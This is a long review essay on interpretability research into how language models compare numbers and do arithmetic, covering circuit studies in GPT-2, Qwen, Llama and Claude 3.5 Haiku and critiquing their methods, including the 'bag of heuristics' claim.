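Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how a model correctly compares numbers. They used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. For each of 10,000 sentences, they added up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones. The average was 81.7 per cent, where 100 would be perfect.

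They found the components responsible by path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. They took the replacement activations from sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, which would lower the score.

The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the MLPs of the last four layers. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The first of the four MLPs mostly affects the output through the other three. The next two raise the scores of all years after the start year, and the last raises the scores of about the first 50, a plausible maximum length for a war or a dynasty.

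When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7 per cent, about nine-tenths of the original. When the inputs were swapped, the score was −36.6 per cent, so the model mostly favoured years that were too early.

Hanna and colleagues found that each important neuron in one of the MLPs raises the scores of some years and lowers those of others, depending on the start year. The ten most important neurons produce a rough version of "greater than" only in combination. Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the MLPs calculate the answer or look up memorised pairs of years, and they place the mechanism somewhere between the two.

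The circuit works on some related tasks, such as price ranges, but it also switches on where it should not. GPT-2 uses the same circuit, and still favours larger numbers, when a sentence gives the year something *ended* and asks for the year it started, and when the years are BC and so count down. This is at least one known example of a model applying a sound ordering in the wrong context, and the 9.11 error would be another if the version or date explanation is right. The two digits in the year task also form a whole number, and a similar mechanism applied to only the 8 and the 11 would choose 11. Hanna and colleagues did not test decimals, so extending their result to them is speculation.

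*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a later method to the same task. Goodfire trained a tool that uses about 590,000 features to imitate GPT-2's MLPs. The company then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the answer, for a prompt about a war that began in 1711.

The actual features are less tidy. One of the most influential favours years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another acts only when the start year ends in a number from 06 to 14, and a third only when it ends in 11. Others favour multiples of 5, and some favour even numbers after odd ones. One favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

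These features look more like special cases than the neurons in the earlier study did, but part of the difference may come from the method. Goodfire selected the features on a single sentence and picked out clear examples by hand, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many sentences. Goodfire also judged the features by their calculated effect on the scores, and reports no test of switching them off.

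Hindupur and colleagues describe how a more capable model compares two numbers in its prompt. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete statements such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The network adds the two sizes as vectors in nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair of numbers corresponds to a point on a plane. Neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of this plane, and some compare the two numbers only within their own region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into an almost perfect signal of which number is larger.

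Much of this effect depends on twelve neurons. When the researchers held those neurons at their original values, moving the point on the map changed the model's answer far less often.

The signal identifies the position of the larger number rather than the number's value. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activity from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the copied activity marked the first number as the larger.

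Many partial comparisons can therefore add up to a dependable one, at least for easy pairs. In these tests, both numbers had two digits and their first digits differed, so comparing the first digits was always enough to find the larger number. But 9.8 and 9.11 have the same first digit, so the model has to know that the 8 stands for tenths while the 11 stands for hundredths. Hindupur and colleagues also show only that this route is sufficient to change the answer, and they allow that the model may have others.

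### Magnitudes that the network may not use

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides the best evidence that a network can hold information it doesn't use in its answer. The questions mix two ways of writing numbers, for example by asking whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 55 per cent right, when guessing would give 50. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, identified the larger number 95 per cent of the time. Across seven small open models, the answers were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time and the probes 93 to 99 per cent.

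It is tempting to conclude that Llama also knows that 9.8 is larger than 9.11 and fails to say so. There are several obstacles.

Yuchi and colleagues did not examine the decimal error. They mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100 per cent accuracy, whereas Transluce measured 55 per cent for the same Llama model on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11. Presumably the same-notation questions used by Yuchi and colleagues included few or no such pairs.

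The probe may also be doing part of the comparison itself. On the map that Hindupur and colleagues describe, a straight line already separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest, before the neurons have compared anything. A probe could find that line and score well even if the network never completed the comparison. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) addresses a related worry, that a probe might extract values the network does not hold. Its probes recovered the numbers in a question better than they recovered random numbers of similar length. This is good evidence that the values are present, but it doesn't show what the network does with them.

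Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the size of each number separately. When two numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent, ranking them by these estimates was no better than chance. The number 9.8 is only 7.6 per cent larger than 9.11, so estimates this imprecise would not show which is larger. The probes that directly predicted which number was larger were more accurate on close numbers, especially in four of the seven models.

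To test whether better internal comparisons lead to better answers, the researchers trained the models on the mixed-notation questions, with and without an extra reward for making the comparison easy for a probe to read. The extra reward raised average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent, but accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 96.4 to 95.8 per cent.

Networks also represent how a number is written, and this can conflict with its size. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the difference in size on a logarithmic scale and from edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one number into the other. Difference in size alone explained about 61 per cent of the variation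 in the ratings, edit distance alone 21 per cent, and the two together 73 per cent.

The mixture also affects decisions. In one test, a chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and can choose between 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, which is closer in value, but 685 differs from 785 by only one character. Llama-3.1-8B chose the number with the more similar digits in 37 per cent of such cases, and in 47 per cent when the numbers had five digits. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 0.02 and 0.41 per cent. Llama 3 encodes every three-digit number as a single token, so the confusion can occur even when the tokeniser does not split the number.

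Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that language models represent each digit separately, and they link this to errors in comparing small numbers. A model that stores digits separately has to line them up by place before it can compare them. If it compares the 8 in 9.8 with the whole 11 in 9.11, it wrongly judges 9.11 to be larger. Neither Levy and Geva nor Marjieh and colleagues show that this happens with decimals.

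The similarity study suggests a way to separate explanations that the table could not. When Marjieh and colleagues labelled the numbers as strings of text, edit distance accounted for 31 per cent of the variation, compared with 16 per cent when they labelled them as integers. Researchers could similarly vary the context for 9.8 and 9.11 by putting them into questions about prices and into the same questions without that context. Mentioning prices should make the error rarer if it comes from reading the numbers as versions or verses, and should have less effect if it comes from a default to comparing whole numbers.

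### Attention heads and the wording of the question

Llama reportedly compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in some question formats but not in others, so context has some effect. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* traces the difference to the attention heads of layer 10. Sandoval patched activity from the format that produces correct answers into the question-and-answer format.

Copying everything a layer produced from the working format into the failing one turned the output into gibberish. Copying just the attention output made the model answer correctly, but only at layer 10. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error.

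Changing the format changes the model's answer but not the tokens for 9.8 and 9.11, so tokenisation, like the association with Bible verses, can explain at most part of the error. If the new format really corrects the error, the model must also have some way to rank the two numbers correctly.

Sandoval goes much further, reporting that the 16 even-numbered heads in the layer handle numerical comparison, and that any eight of them repair the answer while seven or fewer never do. He also reports that the odd-numbered heads never help. This would be strange, because heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbers are little more than labels, so there is no obvious reason for training to sort them into odd and even.

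The preprint also contradicts itself on how many heads the repair needs. The introduction says that it needs all 32 and that no smaller set achieves even partial success, but the abstract says that it needs eight. One table reports a success rate of zero for a single head, while a figure caption says that each even head succeeds on its own.

The reported number of trials is also hard to believe. Sandoval says he tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials for each, which would require about 6.5 million trials across 131,070 combinations. Elsewhere he reports a total of more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time.

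The claim that the repair generalises has a similar problem. He reports an 80 per cent success rate across five pairs of decimals, but only two pairs produced the error. The repair worked on one of them, 9.8 and 9.11 itself, and failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11. The even-and-odd result comes from one author and one model, with no known replication, so it should not count as an explanation of the error. The effect of the format is more believable and easy for others to check.

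Even a successful repair would not show whether the copied activity carries the result of the comparison or only a signal about the format that lets later layers compare properly. A format signal is more likely if Llama resembles Qwen, where the comparison takes place in layers 14 and 15 of 28. Researchers could find out by copying the attention output from a question in the working format where the second number is larger, such as one comparing 9.1 and 9.85. If the model then answered 9.8 to the original question, the copied activity would be carrying information about the format, and researchers would have to look for the faulty comparison in other layers.

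## Arithmetic by many simple rules: the neuron evidence

Researchers know more about how models add and subtract whole numbers than about how they compare decimals, because several teams have traced whole-number arithmetic to individual neurons. The most influential of these studies is by Nikankin and colleagues, who posted it in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They concluded that a model does arithmetic by combining many small rules, rather than by following a general procedure or recalling memorised sums. They called this a "bag of heuristics", a phrase also used in a 2024 post about OthelloGPT, a network trained on a board game.

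Stolfo and colleagues in 2023, and Wei Zhang and colleagues in 2024, had already found which attention heads and MLPs take part in arithmetic and how information passes between them, but not what the MLPs do with the operands. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which divides the field into an algorithm camp and a heuristics camp, lists Stolfo and colleagues' results as evidence for an algorithm, whereas Nikankin and colleagues built on the same results to argue for heuristics. Those results are consistent with either view, so the dispute is about the neurons inside the MLPs.

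### Locating the arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were bare expressions such as "226 - 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and an answer that had to fit in one token. In division only the whole part counts, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The models differ greatly in how well they do this:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
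|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores flatter the two older models, because the answer to about half of the division problems is 0.

For each operation, the researchers took 100 problems that the model solves. They patched one component at a time with its activity on a random other problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and scored the effect with the measure that Stolfo and colleagues had introduced:

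E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

r is the right answer, 158, and r′ is the other problem's answer, 38. P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Both terms are relative changes, so the score has no upper limit. If the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.02, the first term is 19, even though the model is still very unlikely to answer 38. A few prompts like that could dominate an average. Nikankin and colleagues report that the same components scored highest when they used logits instead of probabilities, which removes much of this worry.

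In Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuit consists of the MLPs and a few attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. (The paper gives the average as 0.96, though these four figures average 0.95.)

Using classifiers, the researchers could read the answer from layer 16 onwards. Naganna and colleagues trained similar classifiers, whose accuracy first passed 50 per cent at layer 19 and peaked at 92 per cent at layer 29. The answer therefore forms gradually. Many small contributions would produce this pattern, but so would an algorithm with steps spread over several layers.

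The researchers then patched the neurons in these later MLPs one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. When they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and set the rest to their averages, faithfulness stayed high. This left 3,200 neurons for each operation.

They treated the four operations as separate circuits because, they write, roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Their own overlap figure implies more sharing than that. For any two operations, on average 54 per cent of the neurons that appear on either list appear on both. With 3,200 neurons per list, that means about 2,240 are shared, or 70 per cent of each list, so at most about 30 per cent can be unique to one operation.

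### Five kinds of rule

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activation on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids had clear bands or stripes, and the researchers used these patterns to define five types of rule.

| Type | The neuron responds to | On "226 - 68 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or result within an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
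| Remainder | an operand or result that leaves a given remainder | the result leaves 2 when divided by 3 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or result with certain digits in certain places | the result ends in 8 |
| Equal operands | two identical operands | no response (on "226 - 226 =" it would promote 0) |
| Multiple results | a division with one of two to four particular answers | does not apply |

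The range rule in the table belongs to the layer 24 neuron described earlier. The remainder and digit rules illustrate their types.

Of the whole numbers from 0 to 999, 31 fit the range rule, 333 fit the remainder rule and 100 fit the digit rule. Only 158 fits all three. Suppose each rule has one neuron, which adds 1 point to the logit of every number that fits. Then 158 gets 3 points, but 44 other numbers get 2, among them 128, 152 and 168. A lead of 1 point makes 158 only 2.7 times as probable as each of these numbers, so the model would usually give a wrong answer. With ten such neurons for each rule, the lead grows to 10 points, and 158 gets more than 99 per cent of the probability. The answer is now reliable even though each neuron is as imprecise as before, and losing one or two neurons would hardly matter.

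Some of the real neurons promote particular answers in this way, and the researchers call these neurons' rules direct heuristics. One neuron in layer 31 responds to additions with sums around 250, and the ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259.

Other neurons follow indirect heuristics, meaning they respond to an operand without promoting the result. For example, one neuron in layer 17 responds to operands ending in 2 or 7 (those with a remainder of 2 when divided by 5). Nine of the ten number tokens it promotes most end in 2, but two such operands add up to a number ending in 4 or 9, so the neuron cannot be promoting the sum. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one prepare information for later layers.

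This fits poorly with their description of the mechanism as an unordered combination of rules. If some neurons supply information that others need, the computation is at least partly ordered. The word "bag" describes the neurons' final contributions to the answer better than the steps that lead up to them.

### How a neuron gets its label

A program assigned the labels by comparing every important neuron with every rule. One rule, for example, is that the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. With operands up to 300, there are 45,451 subtractions whose result is not negative, and 4,216 of them fit this rule. The program finds the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron contributes most. If at least 60 per cent of these fit the rule, the neuron gets the label. For a direct heuristic, the contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that its value gives to the right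 answer. For an indirect heuristic, it is the activation alone.

By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule, and many matched several. The researchers looked at some of the remaining 9 per cent by hand and found no pattern they could name.

An overlap of 60 per cent is easier to reach with a broad rule than with a narrow one. A neuron with no connection to arithmetic would overlap with the range rule by about 9 per cent. But it would overlap with the rule "the result is even" by about 50 per cent, because half of all subtractions have an even result, and it would get the label if it responded modestly more to even results. There are also many rules that a neuron could match. The remainder rules alone number 249, with 83 for each operand and 83 for the result. The 91 per cent figure would be more informative alongside the share of unimportant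 neurons that the program labels.

The researchers had no correct labels to check against, so they estimated by hand inspection how many matches were wrong and how many were missing, and used those estimates to choose the threshold. The labels are also somewhat unstable. When Naganna and colleagues classified the same neurons separately on symbols, code and word problems, only 31 per cent got exactly the same rule families in all three, though partial agreement was much higher.

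A neuron's label can be correct even if the neuron does not promote all the numbers the label covers equally. One neuron in layer 29 has the label "the result is divisible by 8", but the ten number tokens it promotes most, such as 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16.

### Switching off the rules

If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing the neurons labeled with one rule should mainly lower the model's accuracy on problems that fit that rule. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems that fit a rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model solves. They then set every neuron labeled with that rule to zero.

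Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent. It is unclear why the starting figure is not 100 per cent, given how the problems were chosen. The model's accuracy on all problems is also 95 per cent. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit than on the others. This comparison matters because setting neurons to zero can harm a network in general, which would affect both groups.

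The researchers give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. A neuron may not respond to every problem its rule covers, so one labeled "the first operand is even" might not activate when that operand is 226. Each problem also fits several rules, so the others still support the right answer when one is removed.

In the second experiment, they took each problem that the model solved, listed the rules that the problem fits, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not apply to the problem. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy much more in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama-3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J. The researchers suggest that a larger model with more modern training develops a more sophisticated set of rules.

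This is the best evidence in the study. It shows that labels based on a neuron's overall pattern predict fairly well which neurons a particular problem depends on. It is also based on direct measurements of accuracy instead of logits.

However, the result is consistent with both a bag of heuristics and an algorithm. A network that subtracts by a strict procedure could have some neurons that work out the last digit and others that work out the hundreds and tens. Some would be labeled "the result ends in 8", and others "the result is between 150 and 180". Removing them would ruin "226 - 68 =" and do less damage to problems with other answers, just as in the experiment. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test how the neurons depend on one another, for example by changing what an early neuron passes on and checking whether later ones respond as a procedure would require.

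### The rules during training

A model might learn an algorithm and later replace it with heuristics, or start with heuristics and keep them. Nikankin and colleagues looked for evidence of either in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They compared the final copy, saved at step 143,000, with copies from every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest they considered good enough at arithmetic.

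The final set of rules built up gradually. Earlier copies had fewer of the final neurons with their final labels. Each intermediate copy also had rule neurons that later lost their role, but the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rule neurons' total contribution in a copy.

The researchers also repeated the second removal experiment on each copy, with 50 solved problems per operation. At every stage, removing the 25 best-matching neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random rule neurons reduced it much less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that this makes another mechanism, based on an algorithm, "unlikely". They add that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture.

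Pythia is a poor basis for that conclusion. In the study's own measurements, the final version gets 4 per cent of subtractions and 30 per cent of additions right. We would not expect a model that almost never subtracts correctly to have a reliable subtraction procedure, so the absence of one tells us little about Llama 3. The bare prompts may also understate what Pythia can do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that it got 77 per cent of sums of numbers below 100 right when the prompt included instructions. The analysis of Pythia's training also starts about a sixth of the way through, so it cannot rule out that the model used a different method earlier.

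The removal experiment has the same limitation at training step 23,000 as at step 143,000. If the labelled neurons were parts of an algorithm, removing them would also ruin the answers at every stage of training.

### Why some answers are wrong

A bag of heuristics should sometimes fail, and Llama-3-8B gets about 5 per cent of the problems wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for these errors on 50 problems the model gets right and 50 it gets wrong.

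On average, the unsolved problems had more matching neurons than the solved ones. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the wrong answers, which is that those problems have too few rules.

The other possible explanation was that the neurons are there but do too little, either because they fail to respond or because their values barely promote the right answer. To check, the researchers added up all the rule neurons' contributions to the logit of the right answer. The total was slightly higher for problems the model solved. They concluded that poor promotion of the right answer is the main reason for the errors.

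This is a weak explanation. A model answers wrongly when some other token gets a higher logit than the right one, so lower support for the right answer is close to a restatement of the error. The measure also leaves out the support for wrong answers. Suppose the right answer to one problem, 158, gets 7 points and the closest wrong answer gets 4, while on another problem the right answer gets 8 and the closest wrong answer gets 9. The model gets the second problem wrong even though its right answer has more support. Since the averages differ only slightly, many solved problems must have less support for the right answer than many unsolved ones, unless the totals hardly vary.

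The solved and unsolved problems may also differ in their mix of operations. Going by the accuracies in the table, if the researchers drew the problems at random from all four operations together, more than half of the unsolved ones would be divisions, compared with fewer than two in five of the solved ones. Division has its own type of rule, and its neurons may contribute more or less than those for addition, so some of the difference in support could be a difference between operations. Comparing solved and unsolved problems within one operation would avoid this.

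The analysis also does not predict which wrong answer the model will give. If the combined contributions of the rule neurons produce the errors, adding up those contributions for every possible answer should predict the particular mistake. For "226 - 68 =", the totals should show in advance whether the model is more likely to answer 148 or 168. Another test would be to strengthen the neurons that failed to respond and see whether the model then answers correctly. Naganna and colleagues come close to this, repairing over 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions by copying in activity from a successful run of the same problem in another format, but this does not explain why the first run failed.

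### From many rules to no algorithm

There is good evidence that individual neurons respond to simple patterns and affect the answer. The further claim that the model has no algorithm depends on several choices in the method.

People defined the types of rule, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a method free of human bias would be better. A program that looks only for simple patterns in single neurons will report only those, even if the neurons belong to a larger procedure. For instance, Anthropic later reported lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that pair one property of the first operand with a different property of the second, and none of the five types covers such a pairing. The researchers say that the unlabelled neurons might also belong to the bag, if people could understand the patterns they follow. That may be true, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because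 a neuron then counts as support whether or not it follows a recognisable rule.

The researchers found the circuit using only problems the model solved. This is a significant limitation for analyzing errors, since the model may use other neurons when it fails. It is less of a concern when looking for an algorithm, because the model would presumably use any reliable procedure it had on the problems it solves, which should have made an algorithm easier to find.

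Their faithfulness score is based on logits, not the number of correct answers, so in principle a circuit could score around 0.95 and get every problem wrong. That is unlikely here, because an independent measurement supports the finding that a few neurons account for most of the arithmetic performance. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons and set the rest to their averages, the model still solved 80 per cent of the additions.

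The restriction to single-token numbers is more serious. Column addition works on separate digits, but Llama 3 receives each number below 1,000 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues concede that studying a model that reads one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions. The range of operands is also small, from 0 to 300. A set of rules that covers this range may do as well as an algorithm, and the difference would appear only with longer numbers.

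Even when each number is a single token, there is evidence of more order than the word "bag" suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama-3-8B for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. They identified neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place, then copied one group's activity from one sum to another. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578. If the groups work separately, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit of the answer, giving 573.

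For addition, the answer changed to the expected number in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Copying the whole activity of the later layers would have changed all three digits, so these results show that the model partly separates its processing of units, tens and hundreds.

In what they call a small, qualitative analysis, Baeumel and colleagues then examined 600 of the neurons in these groups and found rules much like those in the earlier study. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results belonged to the units group. They suggest that some heuristics may be fragments of a digit-by-digit calculation, and that the two accounts "need not be mutually exclusive".

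It cannot account for every label. Whether a number is even depends on its last digit, but its remainder on division by 3, 7 or 13 depends on all of its digits, so a neuron that follows such a rule does not belong to one digit place. The sums in these main experiments also had no carries, which a general addition algorithm must handle. Together, the groups included about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient, so most of these neurons may track a digit without contributing much to the answer.

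Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a different algorithm, based on rotations, for three models including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they acknowledge that it could be one of several methods. Nikankin and colleagues had already replied to an earlier proposal of this kind. They accept that periodic patterns play a part in how models add, but think the mechanism also includes many other types of rule.

The disagreement is partly about what "bag of heuristics" means. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. It uses "bag of heuristics" for any account that explains a model's behaviour by combining such cues, and states that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. In this sense, the term describes the model's behaviour, and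 an algorithm made of many imperfect parts could also fit the description. Nikankin and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is no underlying algorithm. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

### Several circuits in one set of problems

The bag of heuristics may also be partly a product of averaging. Nikankin and colleagues averaged each component's effect over 100 problems per operation. If the model uses one tidy procedure for some problems and a different one for others, the average would mix the neurons of both, which could look like many unrelated rules.

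Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that this kind of mixing can go unnoticed. They looked for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times, once on additions, once on a quite different task, and once on an equal mixture of the two. In the second task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains.

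| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture scores at least as well on both as the specialised ones do. It contains connections from each of them, and only 2 per cent of its connections appear in neither. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a model has a single mechanism. (These scores compare the logits of a right and a wrong answer, so they are not on the same scale as the 0.96 of the earlier study.)

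Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote several versions of each task, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of versions, across four tasks and three models, both circuits worked on each other's version in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

The evidence for addition is much thinner, with only five pairs, all in one model. Both circuits carried over in three pairs, and only one did in the other two. The one-way cases need not mean that there are two mechanisms. When the researchers sorted a mixture of additions by which connections mattered, a circuit from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the reverse, as one would expect if the longer sums use the same machinery plus some more.

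These results do not show that Nikankin and colleagues merged several procedures into one, but their method could not have detected such a merger. Rai and colleagues propose grouping problems that rely on the same connections before looking for circuits. Doing this with the original arithmetic problems could show, for example, whether sums with a carry depend on different neurons from sums without one. If each group used a small and orderly set of neurons, much of the apparent disorder would be a result of averaging across problems. If every group still needed the same wide mixture of rules, the case for a bag of heuristics would be much stronger.

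## Adding 36 and 59 inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has traced how a model answers individual prompts, an approach that avoids averaging several procedures together. It published two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and uses the prompt "calc: 36+59=" as an example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to many kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

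Haiku correctly answers 95. The researchers concluded that it estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit at the same time, then combines the two. These heuristics closely resemble those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3, but here they depend on one another in a definite order.

### From neurons to a graph

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs using features instead. Like a neuron, a feature becomes active when the running vector at its layer matches its pattern closely enough, but it contributes to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one:

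imitated output at layer ℓ = Σ activation × (what the feature writes to layer ℓ)

The sum runs over all features in layers up to ℓ. Training penalises both differences from the real MLP outputs and having many active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

If the transcoder simply replaces the MLPs, its errors build up from layer to layer. When Anthropic also tested the method on an 18-layer research model, the model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts. The prompts were ones that the original model got right but was not very confident about.

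The researchers correct for this separately on each prompt. They record the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs and add it back as a fixed amount, shown in the diagram as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier position, at their values from the real run. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

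They can then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the most likely answers. Each link has a strength:

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influences on a feature add up to its input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "the sum ends in 5" gets 3 from a feature for "6 plus 9", 0.5 from an error node and −1 from everything else. Its input is 2.5, so it becomes active if its threshold is 1. These influences are exact for the stand-in, whereas attribution patching only estimates such effects from a slope. But the stand-in may reach the same output as Haiku by different means.

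Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Removing the minor nodes typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand, and each box in their published diagrams is one of these groups. They treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

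### What each feature responds to

Nikankin and colleagues had plotted each neuron's activity on a grid of operands. Ameisen and colleagues did the same for features, using all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. In these operand plots, the colour of each point shows how active the feature is at the equals sign.

A feature that depends only on the size of one operand appears as a vertical or horizontal band. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as 20 diagonal lines, one for each such sum from 5 to 195. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 appears as 100 points, spaced ten apart in both directions.

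For sums in this range, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active. The researchers needed it because they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from excerpts of ordinary text alone. For example, they took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the text. The labels on Transluce's Bible-verse neurons come from excerpts of this kind, with no operand plot to check them against.

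### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues wrote the graph's labels, which are approximate descriptions.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the operands | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Lookup | near 36 plus near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
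| Property of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Features for sums ending in 95 then combine the results, and the model answers 95. This two-path account is a simplification, because the fuller version in Ameisen and colleagues' paper also has a path of medium precision.

Neither path alone determines the sum. If the estimate is 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 from the true sum is closer to it than to any other number with that last digit. If the estimate were 89, which is 6 too low, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be 10 too low.

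If the model's estimate of each operand is off by less than 2.5, its estimate of the sum is off by less than 5, which is close enough to give the right answer. One of the features for the second number, 59, is labeled "add something near 57", and 57 is within 2.5 of 59.

The network does not literally search for the nearest candidate. The answer is 95 because both groups of features promote it.

This mechanism has no separate step for carrying a 1. In the school method, the tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to 8, and the 1 carried from the units makes 9. The model's size estimate takes in both digits of each number, so it is already in the nineties.

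To add longer numbers reliably, a model would need to estimate the sum much more precisely or work out more of the digits exactly. An error of 5 is about 5 per cent of 95 but only 0.06 per cent of 7,995.

### Why a lookup step is needed

The feature for "6 plus 9" may look like an unnecessary detour, since the network could have a feature that responds directly to sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature of the kind they use cannot do this in one step. Information about the two operands reaches the equals sign separately, so the feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each operand and a constant:

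input = *u*(first operand) + *v*(second operand) + *c*

The feature is active only if this input is above its threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Then both of these are true:

*u*(1) + *v*(4) + *c* > threshold

*u*(2) + *v*(3) + *c* > threshold

Adding the two lines and swapping the second operands gives:

[*u*(1) + *v*(3) + *c*] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4) + *c*] > 2 × threshold

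At least one of the brackets must therefore be above the threshold, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though these sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the "parallelogram constraint". The four sums are the corners of a square on an operand plot.

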